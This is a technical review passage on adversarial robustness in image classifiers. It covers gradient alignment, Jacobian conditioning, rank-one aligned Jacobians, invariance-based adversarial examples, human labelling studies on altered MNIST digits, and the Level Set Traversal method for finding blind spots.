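Christian Etmann and colleagues offered a geometric explanation in 2019. Suppose a linear classifier takes the dot product of the image and a list of weights, and its decision boundary is where the result is zero. The gradient of this output with respect to the image is the list of weights. The distance from the image to the boundary is the image's ℓ2 length times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the image and the gradient. If the length is 30 and the cosine is 0.01, the boundary is 0.3 away, within the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. If the cosine is 0.1, the distance is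 3. A robust linear classifier must therefore have a gradient that aligns with the image to some extent. For neural networks, the alignment gives only a loose upper limit on the estimated distance, so robustness can encourage image-like gradients, but a network with such gradients isn't necessarily robust.

Chan and colleagues tested the reverse direction with a method called JARN. It trains the classifier together with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell real images from the classifier's loss gradients. A small layer first converts the gradients to the range of normal pixel values. The classifier learns to classify images correctly and to produce gradients that the discriminator labels as real images. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

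| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random noise added to images | 94.0% | 67.4% | 44.6% | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| JARN | 93.9% | 67.2% | 50.0% | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| PGD, seven steps | 87.3% | 56.2% | 55.5% | 47.3% | 45.9% |

The result is weak evidence that image-like gradients cause robustness. JARN also adds random noise to its training images, and noise alone accounts for about half of the 15.5%. Accuracy was still falling quickly as the attack took more steps, so a longer attack might have removed most of the remaining advantage. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, JARN's accuracy under 40 steps of PGD was 98.1%. That is about 4 points above the accuracy of the MNIST network trained for certification under AutoAttack, which suggests that PGD missed many of JARN's adversarial examples.

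Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the same idea with a stronger attack. They trained Swin-B to align the direction of its logit gradients with a map of the image's edges, without penalizing the size of the gradients. The network reached 76.80% clean accuracy on ImageNet. Under AutoAttack its accuracy was 35.02%, compared with 0% for the standard network and 56.12% for a PGD-trained one. Image-like gradients can therefore bring substantial robustness, though the gradients may also have become smaller relative to the margin as their direction changed.

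Making the gradients look like edges wasn't enough to make the network robust. In a variant on ResNet-50, the researchers matched only the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel to the edges. The resulting maps had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the edges, but accuracy under ten steps of PGD was only 2.80%. Taking absolute values had hidden rapid flips in the gradient's sign between neighbouring pixels. When the researchers instead matched the signed gradients, the similarity fell to 0.74, but the gradients became smooth and accuracy under the same attack rose to 25.46%.

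## Does adversarial training improve or worsen conditioning?

Roth and colleagues found that adversarial training usually shrinks the singular values of a network's Jacobian. Conditioning depends on how unequal the singular values are, so it can improve, worsen or stay the same as they shrink. The few relevant measurements suggest that adversarial training makes them more unequal, worsening conditioning. But they come from small networks, and the answer also depends on which condition number one uses.

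### Three condition numbers

The condition number of a square, invertible matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. It is 1 if the matrix stretches every direction equally, and it grows without limit as the matrix comes closer to flattening some direction completely. A matrix with a large condition number is ill-conditioned.

The three matrices below each have two inputs and two outputs. The last column gives the length of the input change that moves the output by 1 in the weaker direction.

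| Singular values | Condition number | Largest output change for an input change of length 1 | Input change needed in the weaker direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 1 and 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 and 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

An attacker with a small budget can move the output equally far in all three cases, so worst-case sensitivity doesn't determine conditioning. Lowering the sensitivity doesn't necessarily improve conditioning either. Dividing both singular values by ten leaves the condition number unchanged, lowering only the larger one improves it, and lowering only the smaller one worsens it.

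The penalty that Roth and colleagues derived from adversarial training acts on the largest singular value, so on its own it would improve conditioning. But training also has to keep the true class's score above the others, which preserves some responses and may let others shrink. The final condition number therefore can't be predicted from the form of the penalty.

A classifier's Jacobian is not square, and many input directions have no effect on the output. Its condition number can still be defined as the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one. *Robust Low-Rank Training via Approximate Orthonormal Constraints* (Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition for weight matrices.

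For a whole network, they use a relative condition number. It compares the percentage change in the output with the percentage change in the input, for the worst small perturbation. If changing an image by 1% of its length can change the logits by up to 5% of theirs, the relative condition number at that image is 5. For a smooth network it equals

‖J‖ × ‖x‖ / ‖f(x)‖

where ‖J‖ is the spectral norm of the Jacobian at the image x, and f(x) is the list of logits. The smallest singular value does not appear in this formula. In the two-pixel network from the first section, with logits equal to Jx, the relative condition number is 1.34 at the image (1, 0) and 3 at the image (1, 1). Its maximum over all images is 3, which is also the condition number of the matrix.

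The relative condition number is a better guide to robustness than the spectral norm alone because it stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a constant. It can still be misleading, because adding 100 to both logits changes no prediction but lowers the relative condition number at the image (1, 0) from 1.34 to 0.02.

### Every classifier ignores most directions

As the first section explained, at least 3,062 of the 3,072 independent directions in pixel space have no first-order effect on a CIFAR-10 classifier's logits, regardless of how it is trained. Raising all the logits equally doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so at least 3,063 directions have no first-order effect on them. For ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels and 1,000 classes, at least 149,528 of the 150,528 directions have no first-order effect on the logits. A condition number that includes every input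 direction is therefore infinite for both standard and robust networks.

Balasubramanian and colleagues extended this count from single images to paths between images. In a network of ReLUs, the gradient of a logit is constant within each linear piece. The logit therefore has at most 50 different gradients along a straight path that crosses 50 pieces, and at least 3,022 directions are perpendicular to all of them. At least 2,572 directions are perpendicular to the gradients of all ten logits. A small enough step in one of these directions leaves all ten logits unchanged if it starts from a point on the path that isn't at the edge of a piece.

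These counts depend on the numbers of pixels, classes and pieces, and don't show that a network has a fault. Many of the ignored directions may be noise patterns that a good classifier should ignore. The network is under-sensitive only if moving along an ignored direction changes the true class.

A comparison between standard and robust networks therefore has to use the few singular values that can differ from zero. Even these can be misleading. In the two-pixel network, subtracting the average logit from both logits changes no probability, but it changes the rows of the Jacobian from (2, −1) and (−1, 2) to (1.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1.5), and the singular values from 3 and 1 to 3 and 0. The condition number goes from 3 to infinity, or to 1 if zero singular values are excluded. A fair comparison on CIFAR-10 would first subtract the average logit from every logit, which leaves at most nine nonzero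 singular values.

### Must an ill-conditioned map be too sensitive or not sensitive enough?

Balasubramanian and colleagues argue that ill-conditioning forces a choice between over-sensitivity and under-sensitivity. They consider a linear map with as many outputs as inputs and no zero singular values.

1. The map gives different outputs for any two different inputs, so it ignores no direction completely.
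2. The input change with the greatest effect lies along the strongest singular direction, and the one with the least effect lies along the weakest.
3. If the condition number is 1,000 and the largest singular value is about 1, as one might want in a robust network, the smallest is about 0.001. Very large changes in the weakest direction then barely affect the output.
4. If the smallest singular value is about 1 instead, the largest is about 1,000, and tiny changes in the strongest direction have large effects.

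A compromise between these extremes, such as singular values of 31.6 and 0.032 for a condition number of 1,000, makes the map both fairly over-sensitive and fairly under-sensitive. With that condition number, at least one singular value must differ from 1 by a factor of 31.6 or more, the square root of the condition number.

The argument is correct for square linear maps but is only an analogy for classifiers. Balasubramanian and colleagues treat square linear maps separately from classification, as a setting like regression where every part of the output matters. The argument assumes that a good map stretches every direction by about the same amount, but a good classifier should respond strongly to changes that turn a deer into a horse and hardly at all to changes in the background.

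It also gives no reason why adversarial training would make a network ill-conditioned. A well-conditioned map can still be too sensitive or too insensitive to changes in its input, because conditioning depends only on the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. That ratio is 1 whether both values are 100 or both are 0.01.

A weaker version does apply to classifiers. If the nine singular values at a CIFAR-10 image are very unequal and the largest is small, the relative scores of some classes barely respond to any small change to that image. For a photograph of a deer, this could be part of a blind spot if the classes are "deer" and "horse", but it would do little harm if they are "ship" and "truck". The level-set experiments in the same paper found large regions of constant confidence in robust networks, but they did not measure singular values.

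### Faster decay in a small network

Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2018), in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, compared singular values directly. They trained a network with two hidden layers, of 1,024 and 512 units, on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. They computed the singular values of the Jacobian of the hidden features for each test image, averaged them across images and plotted the 50 largest.

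Adversarial training with FGSM worsened conditioning, as measured by the ratio of the first singular value to the fiftieth. It left fewer dominant singular values than standard training, and the values decayed much faster from the first to the fiftieth. It also reduced the network's response in every direction, including the leading ones.

They also tested their own method, which perturbs the hidden layers during training. It strongly suppressed only the weaker directions and had the highest clean accuracy, at 43.3%, compared with 40.5% for FGSM training and 39.5% for standard training. Unequal singular values therefore don't necessarily reduce accuracy, and may reflect a network that has become insensitive to irrelevant variation.

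The experiment is weak evidence about modern robust networks. Its classifiers were wrong on more than half of the images, the training attack took only one step, and the plot leaves out most of the 512 singular values. The hidden features also include differences that the final layer may discard.

### The most robust Jacobians have rank one

In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect very unequal singular values. They approximate the network around an image x by a linear function, Jx + b, and ask which Jacobian J puts the decision boundary as far from x as possible.

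If the offset b is zero, the true class's lead over another class is the dot product of x with the difference between their rows of J. As Etmann and colleagues argued in the previous section, the boundary is farther away the more closely this difference aligns with the image. Any part of the difference perpendicular to the image adds nothing to the lead but lets an attacker erase it with a smaller perturbation. The most robust linear function therefore has no perpendicular part for any pair of classes, and the distance to its boundary equals the norm of x. Walker and colleagues call a classifier normal-aligned if every row of its Jacobian at each training image is a multiple of that image. Such a Jacobian has rank one, so it has only one nonzero singular value.

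In the linear approximation, this result makes the network robust, because an attacker must erase the whole image to reach the boundary, but also blind, because changes perpendicular to the image have no effect at any size. For example, one could take the part of a ship photograph that is perpendicular to a deer photograph and add any amount of it to the deer photograph without changing any logit. In a real network, the Jacobian changes as the image changes, so the approximation guarantees this only near the original image.

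The three condition numbers give different verdicts on this Jacobian:

| Condition number | Value for a rank-one aligned Jacobian |
|---|---|
| All ten singular values of the logits' Jacobian | Infinite |
| Nonzero singular values only | 1 |
| Relative condition number at the image, with no offset | 1, the lowest possible |

The relative condition number is 1 because the image lies in the direction that the Jacobian stretches most, so no small perturbation changes the output by a larger proportion than it changes the image. Training that moves a network towards this state improves its relative condition number but makes the singular values more unequal.

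Walker and colleagues also explain why standard training leaves perpendicular parts in the Jacobian. In a network without offsets, these parts don't affect the output at the training image, so the ordinary loss doesn't penalise them, but they do affect the output at slightly altered images. Walker and colleagues remove them by penalising the Jacobian's Frobenius norm, which is equivalent to penalising the effect of very small random noise. Adversarial perturbations should expose them even more strongly than random noise does, since an attacker can exploit any steep direction.

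The theorem excludes Jacobians that are zero or too small relative to the offset. Without that condition, a constant function would be the most robust. The exclusion matters because Roth and colleagues' ideal robust classifier is nearly constant around the images of each class. Walker and colleagues argue that weight decay, which penalises large weights, limits the offset and so forces the network to keep a nonzero Jacobian. When they tested this with PGD training on 1,000 MNIST digits, the Jacobian approached zero only under a strong extra penalty, and accuracy then fell severely.

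There is little direct evidence from image classifiers. When Walker and colleagues trained wide residual networks adversarially on parts of CIFAR-10, larger networks aligned more closely with a fixed set of images. That comparison varied network size, not the type of training. In a separate MNIST test, more data augmentation reduced alignment. The leading robust networks use tens of millions of synthetic images, so the theory may fit them less well.

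Low rank can also arise without adversarial training. Walker and colleagues proved that, when the loss on each training example can vary independently, limiting the size of the Jacobian and offset is enough to make the best-fitting classifier normal-aligned. In a simple kernel model with ordinary training and weight decay, the effective rank fell towards one.

They define effective rank as the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. It is 1.81 for singular values of 1 and 0.9, 1.01 for 1 and 0.1, and 1.000001 for 1 and 0.001. A low effective rank therefore shows that one direction dominates, but it hardly distinguishes a condition number of 10 from one of 1,000.

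### A small Jacobian with a poor class layout

Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, asked whether networks with a smaller Jacobian also arrange the classes better internally. The class-layout score is the average distance between the features of images in the same class, divided by the average distance between class centres. A lower score means tighter classes relative to the gaps between them.

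Rajput trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 in several ways. PGD training used 20 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Virtual adversarial training penalises changes in the output under a local attack, and feature matching penalises changes in the internal features under random noise. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the network's final features.

| Training | Frobenius norm of the Jacobian | Layout score, clean images | Layout score, noise of 0.1 | Accuracy from features |
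|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.58 | 1.093 | 1.584 | 68.20% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.01 | 1.276 | 1.524 | 78.75% |
| Feature matching | 8.08 | 0.904 | 1.050 | 79.55% |
| PGD | 2.99 | 1.353 | 1.461 | 67.30% |

PGD training produced the smallest Jacobian and the worst layout on clean images. Shrinking all the features equally would leave the layout score unchanged, so PGD training must have reduced the distances between classes relative to the distances within classes. This fits the idea that robust networks lose some useful responses along with the harmful ones.

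Rajput's results don't show that conditioning worsened, because they include no singular values. The Frobenius norm, unlike the layout score, also depends on the scale of the features, so part of its fall may come from smaller features.

The layout score is also a poor guide to accuracy. Virtual adversarial training had a worse layout than standard training, but its features gave 10.6 points more accuracy. With random noise added to the images, the PGD-trained network had a better layout than the standard one. The Jacobian norm and layout scores for PGD training are averages over three training runs. All other figures come from one run each. The standard network's clean accuracy was about 70%, far below that of a good CIFAR-10 classifier.

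Rajput's explanation is that PGD training suppresses sensitivity in the attack direction and leaves the remaining sensitivity concentrated in other directions. The paper defines an index that could test this, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared response in a chosen direction. Rajput predicts that PGD training drives the index for the attack direction towards its minimum of 1, but under this formula, suppressing sensitivity in that direction raises the index. For example, with singular values of 3 and 1, the index for the stronger direction is 1.1. Reducing the 3 to 0.1 raises the index for that direction to 101.

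The current version of the paper limits its main proof to a linear model with normally distributed inputs and squared error. In that model, a predictor trained to minimise error must stay sensitive to any feature that helps predict the training labels, even one that will be irrelevant later. Rajput's results for deep networks are experimental. The current version also withdraws an earlier claim that equal sensitivity in all directions maximises the index for any fixed direction.

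### Why well-conditioned weights can still help

Some researchers have made networks more robust by lowering the condition numbers of their weight matrices, which seems to conflict with the idea that robust Jacobians are ill-conditioned. In *Neural Networks in Adversarial Setting and Ill-Conditioned Weight Space*, Singh, Sinha and Krishnamurthy (2018) added a penalty that pushes each layer towards an orthogonal matrix, whose singular values are all 1. They tested a convolutional network and a fully connected one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing images in the same format.

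On MNIST, the penalty raised the convolutional network's accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.1 from 79.1% to 87.6%, and its accuracy under a six-step attack from 20.5% to 46.4%. At ε = 0.3, accuracy under FGSM was below 3% with or without the penalty. The table gives the largest condition number of any layer.

| Images and network | Standard | Penalty | FGSM training | FGSM training and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
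| MNIST, convolutional | 17.6 | 3.7 | 121.8 | 23.5 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 995.7 | 251.2 | 1,192.5 | 14.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 15.9 | 5.6 | 114.3 | 23.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 513.3 | 49.0 | 875.9 | 26.5 |

FGSM training alone raised the largest condition number in all four cases, by a factor of about seven in the convolutional networks. It also improved accuracy under FGSM attack far more than the penalty did. Well-conditioned weights therefore aren't necessary for robustness to FGSM, though they may help.

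Combining the two methods raised accuracy under FGSM further. On MNIST, however, the convolutional network's accuracy rose from 96.6% at ε = 0.1 to 97.9% at ε = 0.3, and accuracy that rises with perturbation size is a warning sign of gradient masking.

Savostianova and colleagues give a theoretical reason to keep the weights well conditioned. They show that a network's relative condition number is at most the product of its layers' condition numbers, multiplied by a factor that depends on the activation functions. Five layers with condition numbers of 10 contribute a factor of 100,000 to this bound. If all the singular values lie between 0.9 and 1.1, each layer's condition number is at most 1.22, and five layers contribute a factor of at most about 2.7.

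When a layer has more inputs than outputs, the bound can fail for images that lie mostly in directions the layer ignores. For example, a layer that passes on pixel 1 and ignores pixel 2 has a single nonzero singular value, so its condition number is 1. But at the image (0.01, 1), raising pixel 1 by 0.01 changes the image by 1% and doubles the output, so the relative condition number there is about 100.

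Savostianova and colleagues used the bound to improve low-rank training, which saves computation by giving each weight matrix only a few nonzero singular values. In a small MNIST network with 80% of its parameters removed, ordinary low-rank training made the layers' condition numbers grow enormously. Keeping the nonzero singular values within a narrow band prevented this, and they report that it preserved or improved both clean and robust accuracy. But this condition number covers only the nonzero singular values, so a low-rank layer can score well and still discard every input direction outside its few active ones.

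That removes most of the apparent conflict. Conditioning the weights limits how much more strongly the output can respond to an attacker's direction than to the image's own, and so does a rank-one Jacobian aligned with the image. Both can lower the relative condition number, even though conditioning keeps many responses equal and the rank-one Jacobian leaves only one.

The weights and the Jacobian can also have very different condition numbers. In the previous section's example of two layers that cancel each other, each layer has a condition number of 100, but their product has a condition number of 1. Conversely, two perfectly conditioned layers can produce a Jacobian with a zero singular value if a ReLU between them is inactive.

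Singh and colleagues did find a case in which ill-conditioned weights made a network insensitive to a large change in its input. They moved an image of a zero a distance of 20 along the weakest singular direction of a weight matrix in a fully connected network. The standard network's confidence stayed at 0.999, while the confidence of the network with the penalty fell to 0.105. After they clipped the pixels to valid values, the confidences were 0.916 and 0.454.

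This is a single image, and the penalty can't remove such directions in general. A digit has 784 pixels and the first layer of the fully connected network has 256 units, so there are at least 528 independent directions in which moving the image any distance leaves the output unchanged, with or without the penalty.

### Missing measurements on large robust networks

None of these studies compares the singular values of the logits' Jacobian in a large robust network with those in a standard network with the same architecture and training data. On CIFAR-10, this would take little compute, because the whole Jacobian needs ten backward passes per image, half as many as a twenty-step PGD attack. ImageNet would need 1,000 passes per image, but a sample of images would be enough for a first comparison.

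A useful study would subtract the average logit, report all nine remaining singular values on CIFAR-10, and give the relative condition number separately. It would also repeat the measurement at several points within the perturbation budget, because the Jacobian of a standard network can change quickly near an image. These results would describe only the response to small changes, so finding a blind spot would also require following the weak directions until people see a different object.

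## Why do robust networks ignore large changes that people notice?

Standard networks also have blind spots, where the network gives the same answer even though the image has changed to show something else, so adversarial training can't be the only cause. Adversarial training does make blind spots worse when the perturbation budget is large enough to change what an image shows. The effect of the small budgets used for photographs is less clear, and two kinds of experiment seem to disagree.

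### Changing an image while keeping its logits

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built invertible classifiers, which turn an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers and can reconstruct the image exactly from that list. For ImageNet photographs, the first 1,000 numbers serve as the logits, and the rest do not affect the classification.

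The researchers ran one photograph through the network and kept its logits, then ran a second photograph and kept the outputs that the network doesn't use to classify. They combined the two and ran the network backwards to produce a new image. It looked like the second photograph but had exactly the logits of the first. With this method, they could pair almost any image content with any set of logits.

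The network was about as accurate as a ResNet-18, misclassifying 29.5% of ImageNet validation images compared with 30.4%. The researchers also found the same weakness in a ResNet-152, which isn't invertible, by altering an image until its logits nearly matched those of another.

A thousand logits can't distinguish all photographs, so some different images must have the same logits. The problem is that the numbers the network ignored contained information about the class. On MNIST, a second classifier that used only those numbers was more accurate than the one that used the logits. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, which trains the logits to predict the training labels. Once a few clues are enough to do that, the loss does little to make the network use the rest.

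An invariance-based adversarial example is an altered image whose true class has changed although the network's output hasn't. The same image can also be an ordinary adversarial example, depending on which image it was made from. Suppose a network labels a picture of a terrier "goose". If the picture was made from a photograph of a goose, the network is under-sensitive, because it missed a large change. If it was made by slightly altering a photograph of a terrier, the network is over-sensitive, because a small change altered its output.

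### When the budget includes another class

All of these networks had standard training. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) studied the effect of robustness itself in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. They began with a classifier that gives every image the same answer, which no attack can change. This classifier also misses every change of class. They concluded that researchers should measure under-sensitivity as well as accuracy and robustness.

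In one of their examples, a single fault causes both kinds of failure. Each input has 500 coordinates, and its class depends on its distance from the origin, which is 1 for the first class and 1.3 for the second. The classifier leaves out ten coordinates when it computes this distance. An attacker can change a first-class input along those ten coordinates until its true distance is 1.3, and the classifier's answer stays the same. For a typical input, this takes a change of about 0.7. An attacker can also take a second-class input and shift some of its length from the other 490 coordinates into the ten. The true distance is still 1.3, but the classifier computes a smaller one and changes its answer.

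For images, the problem arises when the perturbation budget is too large. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines ε* as the size of the smallest change that alters a given image's true class. If the training budget is larger than ε*, adversarial training teaches the network to keep the original label even when the image has changed class. If the budget is smaller, changes that exceed it but preserve the class can still fool the network.

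No single budget avoids both errors, because a norm doesn't measure what people see. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple was an ℓ2 change of 19, and random noise of the same size was imperceptible, so a budget that includes the noise also includes the pineapple.

A better measure of distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfect one is as hard as classification. Suppose a distance always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. One example of each class would then be enough to classify any new image, since the closest example would always have the right class.

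### Features that are too robust

A network can misclassify such images and still score well on ordinary test images. To explain how, Tramèr and colleagues constructed a distribution with a feature that is more robust than the true class.

The true class is +1 or −1. The first feature is always half that value, 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign defines the class. The second feature is 1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the class in the real world. But whoever assembled the data set removed unusual examples, and the second feature matches the class in, say, 95.5% of those that remain. The table compares two classifiers, leaving out the small share of wrong labels that the full model includes.

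| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.49 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.99 | Agreement with the true class, ε = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the first feature | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Sign of the second feature | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 0% |

With a budget of 0.99, an attacker can reverse the first feature and so change the true class. The first classifier correctly changes its answer too, but the usual test counts this as an error because it keeps the original label. The second classifier never changes its answer, so an answer that was right before the attack is now wrong. If the answer was already wrong, the attacker leaves the input alone. Training with this budget would favour the second classifier, while training with a budget below 0.5 would favour the first.

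In the general theorem, the second feature matches the class with probability (1 + 1/(1 + α))/2, and the second classifier has a robust accuracy of at least 1 − α/2 at ε = 0.99 but never agrees with the true class under attack. The table uses α = 0.1. The model also contains many weak features like those in the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues. The most accurate classifier for the data set uses these features too, which allows much smaller changes to fool it.

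Tramèr and colleagues give a real example of an overly robust feature. The number of pixels brighter than one half presumably has little to do with whether a handwritten digit is an 8, but it predicts the 8s in MNIST fairly well. MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, so a change of 0.4 in a pixel's brightness rarely moves it across that threshold.

### The MNIST test

To see whether robust networks rely on such features, Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits without using any network. For each of 100 test digits, they rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training digits of other classes to find one that closely matched it. They then changed each pixel of the test digit by at most 0.3 or 0.4 to bring it closer to the match. Forty people classified the altered digits, which were mixed with unaltered ones. An alteration counted as a successful attack if at least 70% of them agreed on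 a new class.

People changed their answer for 21 of the 100 digits at a budget of 0.3 and for 37 at 0.4. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand, with a success rate of 26% at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4.

The next table shows how often three networks agreed with people's new answers. Binary-ABS is a robust classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. This erases a stroke with a brightness of 0.49, although a person can see it clearly.

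| Network | Unaltered digits | Changed digits, ε = 0.3 | Changed digits, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99% | 33% | 51% |
| PGD training with ε = 0.3 | 99% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 99% | 0% | 8% |

The standard network also missed many of the changes, but both robust networks missed far more. The column for 0.3 covers only 21 digits, so each digit accounts for about 5 percentage points. Still, every robust network tested did worse than the standard one at both budgets. Agreement also fell steadily as the training budget increased.

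One network was certified to keep the correct class on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On 100 digits that the automated attack had altered by that amount, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 60%, according to the paper's introduction. The results section puts the agreement at 63%, which fits better with the 37 digits whose class had changed. On the 50 digits edited by hand, the network agreed with people on 12%. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it guarantees that the network's answer stays the same even when the change alters the correct answer.

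### Does this happen with small budgets?

MNIST is unusual because researchers can train networks to resist changes to each pixel of up to 30% or 40% of the brightness range. The usual ℓ∞ budgets are about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 1.6% on ImageNet. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the same trade-off will affect other images once networks become robust to larger changes.

Most of their examples from photographs use changes larger than current budgets allow. Mahmood Sharif and colleagues found that changes of 25/255 could reliably mislead people on CIFAR-10, and Tsipras and colleagues used changes of 32/255 to turn images of one class into images of another. Some researchers have tried to train CIFAR-10 networks at 32/255, where the MNIST problem probably recurs. On ImageNet, Kenneth Co and colleagues made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain with a change of 16/255, four times the usual budget.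 The goldfinch that became a pineapple needed an ℓ2 change of 19, while a budget of 4/255 allows at most 6.1 on a 224 × 224 photograph.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that even with a smaller budget of 8/255, an attack can make some CIFAR-10 images look like another class to people. Those images aren't blind spots, because the attack also changed the network's answer. Finding blind spots within the budget would require a search for changes that people notice but that leave the network's answer the same, and none of these studies ran one with human raters on CIFAR-10.

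The distances between images in a data set also can't show whether a change is small enough to preserve the class people see. Yang and colleagues found that MNIST digits of different classes were much further apart than 0.3. A change of that size could still alter the class people saw, because an altered digit can look like another class without matching any digit in the data set.

A small training budget could also cause blind spots in a second way, because under-sensitivity can extend further beyond the budget than robustness does. On MNIST, a network trained with ε = 0.2 had only 6% accuracy against PGD at 0.3, but it was more likely than a standard network to miss changes of class at 0.3 and 0.4. Tests on photographs should therefore also include changes far outside the budget.

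### Level Set Traversal

Balasubramanian and colleagues designed the Level Set Traversal algorithm for this purpose. It starts from a source image, such as a goose, and moves towards a target image of another class, such as a Scottish terrier, while the network's confidence in "goose" stays high. On ImageNet, it repeats these steps up to 400 times:

1. It subtracts the current image from the target, which gives the change still needed.
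2. It computes the gradient of the loss for "goose" with respect to the pixels.
3. It removes the component of the needed change that lies along the gradient. The remainder runs along the level set.
4. It moves the image by 1% of the remainder.
5. It adds a correction of at most 0.002 per pixel value in the direction that raises the confidence, because a step of any finite size can drift off a curved level set.
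6. It stops if the confidence has fallen more than 0.2 below that of the source image.

In the two-pixel network from the first section, the gradient lies along the direction (1, −1). If the target is brighter by 0.6 in pixel 1 and 0.2 in pixel 2, the component of this difference along the gradient is (0.2, −0.2). The remainder is (0.4, 0.4), so the algorithm brightens both pixels by 0.004 and computes a new gradient.

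Without the correction, the final images for a standard ResNet-50 had a root-mean-square difference of 0.093 from their targets, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A correction of at most 0.0002 reduced the difference to 0.007.

A standard network barely obstructs the search. Without any obstruction, each step would close 1% of the remaining gap, making it about 20 times smaller after 400 steps than after 100. For the standard ResNet-50, it was about 18 times smaller, falling from 0.141 to 0.008. The final image looked like a terrier, but the network still classified it as a goose with almost complete confidence.

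Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, explore similar regions without a target. At each step, their algorithm uses the Jacobian to find all directions with no first-order effect on the output, then picks one at random. This preserves the whole output rather than only the confidence in one class, but the computation grows with the cube of the input size.

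### Star-shaped level sets

The algorithm's path from the source image to the final image can bend, but the network's confidence in the source class usually stays high along the straight line between them too. On the standard ResNet-50, it averaged 0.96 along these lines. Balasubramanian and colleagues found such lines for every target they tried, so they describe the region of high confidence as star-like, with the source image at the centre and an arm reaching towards each target. Confidence drops quickly just beyond the final image at the end of each arm.

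Ordinary adversarial examples don't show this shape. When the researchers altered a source image so that a standard ResNet-50 assigned it to the target's class, the network's confidence in that class was high at the altered image and at the target, but fell almost to zero on the straight line between them.

The arms may be common because, as the conditioning section explained, thousands of directions can remain perpendicular to every gradient along a path.

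### Are the blind spots larger in robust networks?

To measure how wide these regions are, Balasubramanian and colleagues formed triangles with a source image and two final images as corners, then averaged the confidence in the source class over 66 blends of the three. They tested standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S (a small vision transformer) on ImageNet, and WideResNets on CIFAR-10. In the table, distance is the root-mean-square difference between the final image and its target. LPIPS measures visual difference using another network's features, and lower values mean two images look more alike.

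| Images and network | Distance | LPIPS | Source confidence | Line confidence | Triangle confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, standard | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, robust | 0.029 | 0.057 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S, standard | 0.011 | 0.024 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S, robust | 0.046 | 0.219 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
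| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 0.109 | 0.074 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, training that reduces excess margin | 0.113 | 0.079 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, training that also perturbs the weights | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training "demonstrably exacerbates under-sensitivity". Their slides, *Exploring Blind Spots of Vision Models*, describe adversarially trained models in general as "significantly more under-sensitive". The ResNet-50 results support this best. Average confidence over the triangle was 0.56 for the standard network and 0.83 for the robust one, even though the robust network was less confident about the source images. The gap is wider away from the two lines that start at the source. If the 66 blends form a regular grid, 21 of them lie on those lines,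 and the average over the rest is about 0.37 for the standard network and 0.78 for the robust one.

The other networks don't show the same clear rise. For DeiT-S, triangle confidence fell from 0.68 to 0.59 and line confidence from 0.94 to 0.73. On CIFAR-10, triangle confidence rose slightly for two robust networks and fell for the third. Relative to source confidence, however, all three CIFAR-10 networks became less responsive, while DeiT-S stayed about the same.

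The researchers also report the share of each triangle where confidence stays within a fixed distance of the source's. For a tolerance of 0.2, this share was 83% for the standard CIFAR-10 network and more than 99% for all three robust ones. But the tolerance sets a lower confidence threshold for the TRADES network (0.55) than for the standard network (0.79). The correction step raises confidence, which may widen the difference further because the robust networks have more room for an increase.

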